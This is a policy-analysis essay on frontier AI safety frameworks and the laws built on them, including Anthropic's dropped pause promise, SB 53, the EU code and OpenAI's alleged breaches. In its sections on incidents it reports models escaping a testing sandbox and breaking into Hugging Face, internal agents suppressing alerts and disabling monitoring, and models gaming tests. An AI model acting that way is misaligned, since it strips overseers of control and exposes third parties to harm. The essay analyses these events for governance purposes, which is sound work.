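Some changes, such as the new weapons threshold, can't be classed simply as stronger or weaker. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the weapon need only be about as bad as COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the few specialists who could design it. The threshold therefore now covers less destructive weapons, but it no longer covers a model that could significantly help a team make a far worse one without being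 able to replace a specialist.

Several rules changed just as they were about to affect decisions. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automated research, but added that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. A suspicious reader will conclude that Anthropic changes its limits as it gets close to them. But people also discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the threshold did not require one.

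According to GovAI, the second version of the policy widened the circumstances in which Anthropic could lower its safeguards because of a rival. The log's entries for 2024 and 2025 don't mention this change, although it made every other commitment in the policy conditional.

### The promise to pause

The old promise last appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic committed not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had put in place "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The company would have to pause if a model was going to reach a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

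The first version of Anthropic's policy had an escape clause for extreme emergencies, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, the clause applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So by late 2024 Anthropic had promised to pause unless a less careful rival was about to reach the threshold, a much weaker promise than many people thought it had made. GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

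Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed the promise. The company had started from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from its existing safeguards and promises stronger ones only if rivals have them or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Suppose a careful developer's models carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless rival's carry 4%, for a total of about 5%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4%. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the rival's risk by more than one percentage point. This could happen if the rival gains customers and grows faster, or if it no longer has the careful developer's safety research to copy. The argument therefore depends on how much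 influence the careful developer has over the others, which nobody has measured. Anthropic also conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The second argument is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive resembles the ratchet effect.

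Later events partly test this argument. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock market filing, which says the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The announcement fits the argument, since the company made the admission once it no longer risked an automatic pause. But it may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits, which a company about to sell shares to the public can face if it leaves out something important. The admission may also have been late. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

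GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first, then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option because using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting high risk will not convey the seriousness of the danger to the public as a pause would have. They would have liked more unconditional promises in return, such as a minimum number of staff working on the safety goals.

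Others were less forgiving. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, reviewers accused the industry of moving the goalposts. The institute advised Anthropic to restore the promise. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared in November 2026 that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

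### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, with some citing what competitors do. That description covers rather different texts. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, has both a halt at the Critical level and a competitor clause, which weakens the pledge but hardly voids it.

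The same companies have widened their frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers models that manipulate people, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and models used only inside the company. Meta has added provisions on loss of control and explains in more detail how it identifies risks. Like Anthropic, both companies now address more dangers but promise less about stopping.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each made this conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

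The retreat elsewhere doesn't seem to have started with Anthropic's rewrite, which GovAI had worried other companies would use as an excuse. OpenAI's clause about rivals appeared in April 2025, ten months before the rewrite. Anthropic's own wider escape clause came earlier still, so copying is possible, but the companies may also have faced the same competition and drawn the same conclusion.

### Two attempts to score the frameworks

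In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for the research group SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose company A scores 80 for outside audits and 0 for security, while company B scores 20 and 60. Both average 40, but a company that copied A's audits and B's security would average 70. The ceiling for the real frameworks was 54%, three times their median score.

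| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could most easily borrow practices from other industries. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer in charge of risk, but the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. If companies were learning from one another, the median should move towards the ceiling over time, but we cannot tell from a single round of scores whether it has. The ceiling also reflects only what at least one company has already promised, and even the imaginary company would miss almost half the marks.

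Stelling and colleagues concluded that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. They warned that when a company publishes no change log, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible adaptation or a weakening. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing, so a company could decide not to take such a step without revising its framework.

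The 2025 study's method has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The scoring involved judgment, and a company's document may not match what it does. The standard came from an earlier paper led by one of the researchers. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so its results can't be used to judge that version.

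The Future of Life Institute publishes a broader assessment. For the fourth edition, in Summer 2026, it gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, and a panel of seven academics and campaigners graded the companies. Frameworks are one of six areas that make up the overall grade.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Frameworks only, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
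| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Four companies' grades fell and one rose, but these changes do not show that frameworks got worse, because the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, that could lower a company's grade even if its framework stayed the same. Panel members also set their own weights for the indicators, and the institute does not publish individual grades. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D− for frameworks although neither has published one, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

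Both ratings put Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the institute judges frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI. The panel's criticism of the pause pledges is easier to check, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

### More frameworks, fewer promises to stop

The best evidence that the frameworks have grown stronger overall is that more companies have adopted one. A company without a framework has made no promises that outsiders could hold it to, so even a vague framework is usually an improvement. GovAI reports that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, and that these documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

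Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes him asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Standards could plausibly rise this way without a regulator, but his only evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The Seoul summit's deadline is a competing explanation, since several companies published their first frameworks in the month it fell.

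More companies now have frameworks, but four have loosened their promises to stop, including the developers of the most capable models. A promise to stop is the only part of a framework that limits risk when the other safeguards are not ready, so a new framework at a company well behind the frontier cannot make up for the loss. However, the lost promises were weaker than they appeared, because they had escape clauses, the companies themselves decided when the promises applied, and informed observers doubted that anyone would keep them.

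The written frameworks seem mostly to be converging on a middling norm. Companies that had no framework have adopted one, and the company with the strictest promise has relaxed it. Reporting is an exception, because Anthropic was already the leader and has moved further ahead. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes numbered claims about why its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through goals of their own, gives evidence for each, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. It resembles an offshore safety case in form. In March 2026 GovAI knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

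### What the companies have done

Most evidence on whether companies keep their promises comes from the companies themselves. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had also omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. It then relaxed two of the rules it had broken, on the testing interval and the safety margin, and clarified a third.

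The promises companies made in Seoul are easier to check. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral both promised to publish a framework. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Zhipu still had none, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

The record on safeguards is better. GovAI found that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection when it rewrote its policy. The company has also met some of its public goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways past its own biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It had only "moderate confidence" of doing so by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October 2026, although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

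Hacking is the clearest example of a company doing more than its policy required. In early 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser. Anthropic had just removed references to cyber operations from its policy, and earlier versions had only kept them under assessment, without a formal threshold. No threshold therefore obliged Anthropic to hold Mythos back, but it restricted the model and in June publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds, which suggests that officials saw more risk in the release than Anthropic did.

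Both leading companies have since slowed down without waiting for the joint pause they had said they wanted. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of its internal models got around security controls and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. He said that no security incident had prompted this. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes the step as a pause in general releases. These are different measures, since a company can keep training more dangerous models without releasing them, or keep releasing existing models after it stops training.

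The delay is to last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These steps are larger than any its policy currently requires. They also bear on the collective-action argument, because Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors do not seem to have thought that a short delay would ruin the company, although other news could have moved the price. They might react differently to a delay of many months.

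Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposes a law requiring all companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The shorter period is consistent with competition limiting what a company will do alone.

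This voluntary restraint is real, but outsiders cannot rely on it in advance. Under the old promise, they could at least have asked whether the required safeguards were in place before training resumed. In January, Anthropic will decide whether it has made enough progress, and no published standard defines how much is enough.

### Whether the risk has fallen

No frontier model is known to have caused a catastrophe of the kind these frameworks address. Three years without one is very weak evidence that the frameworks work, just as 20 years without a disaster in the North Sea could not prove that safety cases worked. Smaller incidents are more common, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. But models have become more capable, more people use them, and companies monitor them more closely, so a rise in incidents would not by itself show that developers had become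 less careful.

The closest thing to a measure of the outcome is an expert estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. METR's reviewers had extensive access to private information. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so. The conclusion covers only the risks from automated research at one company on one date. If outside reviewers assessed every major developer's new models in the same way, their estimates could eventually show whether the risk was rising or falling.

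## Laws that rest on the developers' own frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to seek a fine when a large AI developer breaks its own safety framework. The state's law, SB 53, turned the framework from a voluntary promise into a rule that the developer writes and a court can enforce. But no Californian official has to approve the framework before the developer uses it, so the law lacks the main protection in Braithwaite's proposal. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's code of practice also calls for developers to write a framework.

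### What the framework must contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. The table covers seven of them.

| The framework must describe how the developer... | What the law leaves to the developer |
|---|---|
| Sets and tests capability thresholds | Where each threshold lies |
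| Applies safeguards when a model is dangerous | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| Reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house | Who decides, and what would stop a release |
| Uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards | How much access the outsiders get |
| Protects the weights of unreleased models | The level of security |
| Identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | The procedure |
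| Manages risks from its own use of its models, including models that evade oversight | How much risk is acceptable |

The other three are how the developer draws on national and international standards, how it updates the framework, and how it makes sure staff follow it.

The law sets no minimum for any of these. One developer could place its biological threshold at helping a novice and another at replacing a world expert, and both texts would cover the topic. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. That probably goes too far. The law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a court could decide that a text with no mitigation is not a framework,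 though a weak framework would be much harder to challenge.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, including their results and the extent of any outside involvement. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

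### Changing a rule or breaking it

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Nobody has to accept the justification, and the change can weaken the framework.

A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test, and a new model scores 65. Waiting for better safeguards would cost the company $40 million in lost sales. Releasing the model anyway would risk a penalty of up to $1 million. Raising the limit to 70 and publishing a reason would bring no penalty. Unless bad publicity or another law makes the last two options much more expensive, the company will keep to the limit only as long as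 it wants to.

A single maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, whose revenue is just above $500 million. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made developers' assessments of risk from internal use confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. The final law requires no audits, but according to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, from 2030, of whether developers were following their own protocols.

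Two of the reporting duties also let developers choose how to comply. Under one, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The law does not define "reasonable", and outsiders cannot easily compare companies' schedules because the summaries are confidential.

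The other choice is to follow a designated federal standard. That option applies only to reporting critical safety incidents, so a developer must still write a framework and follow it.

### Why developers keep two texts

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that would reflect its view of best practice, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law requires. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. The older Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach.

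There is an innocent explanation for having two texts. California's law applies to models above a certain amount of training computation and defines catastrophic risk by casualties and dollars of damage, while OpenAI's older framework uses different definitions and no legal computation threshold. The compliance texts are also broader in some respects. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks, which the company removed from its voluntary policy in February 2026. OpenAI's covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three risk categories in its older framework.

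The other explanation is that a company will keep its strictest promises out of any document that could get it fined. If Anthropic had used its voluntary policy as its legal framework, four lapses like those it found in the policy's first year could have led to fines of up to $4 million.

Comparing promises where the definitions match helps test these explanations. OpenAI's older framework and its compliance text describe almost the same upper threshold in biology, which the older framework calls Critical. That framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches this threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the compliance text's section on safeguards, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not explicitly promise to halt development. Legal definitions cannot explain that difference. The compliance text also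 applies to models used inside the company only "in some cases", and OpenAI uses its risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".

The differing definitions explain why a company would write a second text, but not why the halt stayed in the first. This does not prove that OpenAI set out to avoid liability, since any cautious lawyer would recommend copying only what the law requires. The separation may even benefit the public, because companies might delete promises from their voluntary policies if breaking any of them carried a fine.

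The law also partly covers the voluntary texts. Its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a company that published a strict policy with no intention of following it could break the law without breaching its compliance framework. A prosecutor could also argue that a voluntary policy meets the law's definition of a framework, whatever the company calls it.

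### The European code

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The law itself sets these duties, so a developer cannot remove them by rewriting its framework.

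A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's code of practice or by other adequate means, which the European Commission assesses. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, the developer writes a framework, defines its own tiers of risk and decides in advance which risks are acceptable. It then sends the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. One of the EU's compliance options therefore has developers write their own rule, but an official body reads the result. The public may see less, since OpenAI describes its compliance document as only a public summary of the framework it wrote for the EU.

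OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

In guidelines published that summer, the Commission warned companies outside the code to expect more requests for information. It suggested that they compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. This resembles the audit in a screening menu. A company with good methods of its own can justify them, while one that wants to do less should find the code easier. But the choice will sort companies that way only if the Commission examines the alternatives closely, because otherwise staying outside the code becomes the easier option.

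The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A fine that large could change the decision in the hacking-test example, but it also gives developers a stronger reason to word their frameworks cautiously.

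### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it would have required developers to have reasonable safeguards and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Courts would then have had a standard that the developer did not write. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The final law still gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days, and it raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

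Illinois has also enacted a law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with those of California and New York as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the three laws have much the same design, a developer has little to gain by moving from one state to another, but a weakness in the design is likely to appear in all three.

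Federal law could override all of these state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026.

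The federal government has also turned to a voluntary scheme. In October 2026, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out, and that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. If Congress replaced the state laws with such a scheme, developers would keep their frameworks but might no longer be legally required to follow them.

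### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, made the first public accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

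OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It also conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had therefore written an unclear rule, interpreted it in its own favour and explained the interpretation in the safety report for the model it was releasing. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not require unclear frameworks to be read that way.

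That dispute was about the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published its separate compliance text three months later, which may raise the suspicion that it wanted to be judged by a document it was less likely to breach. European rules could also explain the timing. OpenAI needed a framework for the European code too, and the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin.

The new text soon led to a second set of accusations. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. In its compliance text, OpenAI describes three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. Yet in the safety reports for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6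 Astra in September, OpenAI reported results under the Preparedness Framework instead and did not give a tier for any of these risks.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Its position on cyberattacks is reasonable, because it had publicly classified Astra as Critical, and the description of that level is close enough to that of the compliance text's third tier for readers to work out the result. Its position on loss of control is harder to defend, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. OpenAI states in its compliance text that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. If it did so for these models, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. If it did not, it may have failed to follow its own framework. Its best defence would probably be to cite the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" and its warning that most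 of the loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory.

The official response has focused instead on the break-in at Hugging Face. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice announced that it was investigating the break-in while monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

### The incident that SB 53 did not reach

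OpenAI models escaped a testing environment that was supposed to isolate them, then broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed this itself. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | How it applies to the break-in |
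|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury | Nobody stole the weights or suffered a reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The known harm was far below 50 serious casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury | OpenAI lost control, but without a reported injury |
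| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | The closest match, but it requires deception as well as escape |

For most incidents, the duty to report begins only after someone has been hurt. A regulator that wants to prevent disasters needs to hear about near misses, because they can reveal a problem early, as small gas leaks on an oil platform can before an explosion. This is a larger problem than the gap people often describe, a failure to cover models that are still in testing. The definition of a frontier model does not depend on release, and a framework must address risks from internal use.

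The fourth category is meant to catch some near misses and may prove important. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The developer is the first to judge whether such an event must be reported, which depends on whether the model used deception and how much the event reveals about catastrophic risk.

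In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The first proposal would lower the threshold for harm, since a break-in could count even if it injured no one and caused less than a billion dollars of damage.

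The request fits the theory that a firm may want a higher standard once it expects to meet it anyway. OpenAI was already tightening its own testing, and a legal duty would make its rivals pay for similar precautions. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed comparable escapes within days of OpenAI's. But OpenAI's definition was narrow, and might not cover a model that disabled its own monitoring without breaking into anyone else's systems.

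On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

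Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count them differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which may matter more to the company.

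The lawsuit shows the value of a duty that the company cannot rewrite, because public nuisance law applies to OpenAI whatever its frameworks contain. However, Bonta also uses OpenAI's assurances about safety as evidence of deception, and other developers may conclude that they should make fewer such assurances.

### "Trust but verify" and its critics

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) offer the fullest defence of the approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that governments may entrench policies that do not work if they write detailed rules now, but may expose the public to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. It lets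 companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and relies on public bodies to check their claims.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued against this a year earlier. It called SB 53 a good first step but said the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also objected that the law sets no standard for the companies' promises, gives officials no emergency powers, and would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it had found in a model already in use. It proposed letting federal agencies turn the industry's best practices into minimum requirements.

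The first year of SB 53 supports the critics on verification, which has depended mostly on people and powers outside the law. A nonprofit found the missing risk tiers by reading published documents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to state investigators. The investigators were looking into an incident that the law did not require OpenAI to report. The trust half of the design has still produced some of the evidence its defenders hoped for. The Midas Project could not have compared OpenAI's conduct with its compliance framework if no law had led OpenAI to publish one.

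The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The California report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification, and the critics quote this passage against the law. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents, but they treat these as improvements to make while implementing the law. The critics doubt that a law without audits or minimum standards should become the national model.

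Some of the defenders have close ties to the parties. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report and helped lead the California report, now works at Anthropic. Another co-writer of the Carnegie report has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The Carnegie report discloses these moves and says all three people did their work on it beforehand, so the moves are a reason to read its judgments carefully but not to dismiss them.

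From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so the public may learn how many incidents there were but not which developers had them.

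## Does chosen compliance suit catastrophic risk?

California lets AI developers choose their own precautions against events that could kill large numbers of people. Most of the older schemes deal with smaller or slower harms. If a company gives a poor reason for keeping its chair too long, shareholders may lose money, and a weak climate pledge worsens a problem that other countries can partly offset. Nobody could offset an engineered pandemic, so the arguments for choice in those fields may not hold for frontier AI.

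### The case for letting developers choose

A company that trains a model sees its training data, internal tests and mistakes, while officials usually see only a report. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, adds that leading AI companies generally have more technical expertise and money than the officials who oversee them. But developers could still miss a dangerous ability before release, because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers also know less than intelligence agencies about who is trying to build a biological weapon. Outsiders can check a developer's conclusions if they have access to its data, as METR did at Anthropic. The developer's expertise is therefore a better reason to let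 it write its own rule than to let it judge whether the rule is good enough.

Methods of building AI also change faster than governments can write rules. In Friedman's example, a law requires safety audits only for models above a certain size, and developers then find ways to make smaller models just as dangerous. This is a good reason not to write a particular test or filter into law, but a weaker reason not to have a floor, because a limit on how often attackers may defeat a model's safeguards still makes sense after the safeguards change. Rapid change can also make the developers' own rules outdated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that some safety techniques may work only up to a certain level of ability, or fail when abilities jump. A developer that reviews its framework once a year, as California requires, could be relying on a technique that no longer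 works on its newest model.

A third argument is that early rules may lock in bad practices. Waiting is also dangerous, so the strength of this argument depends on the size of the risk. Suppose an early rule would cost the industry $20 billion a year for five years, or $100 billion in total. If it worked, it would remove a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster as expensive as the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate Friedman cites. The expected loss from that risk over five years is $400 billion, so the rule is worth having if it has more than a one in four chance of working. If the yearly risk were only 0.1%, the rule would cost more than it saved even if it were certain to work. People who disagree about early regulation may just disagree about the yearly risk. Letting developers choose can also lock in a bad practice, since New York and Illinois have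 already adopted much the same design as California.

Finally, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's law partly on the ground that if developers protect their models in different ways, everyone can learn which way works best. But catastrophes, like fires on oil platforms, are too rare to show which developers are careful. Over five years, a developer with a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has a 90% chance of avoiding one, and a developer with a 0.1% yearly chance has a 99.5% chance, so both will probably have a clean record.

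Developers can learn more by comparing how often attackers defeat their safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes falling success rates, as reported by developers, for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Letting developers choose their own compliance route could produce useful evidence of this kind if they all ran similar tests and published the results.

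### Who bears the harm and who can pay for it

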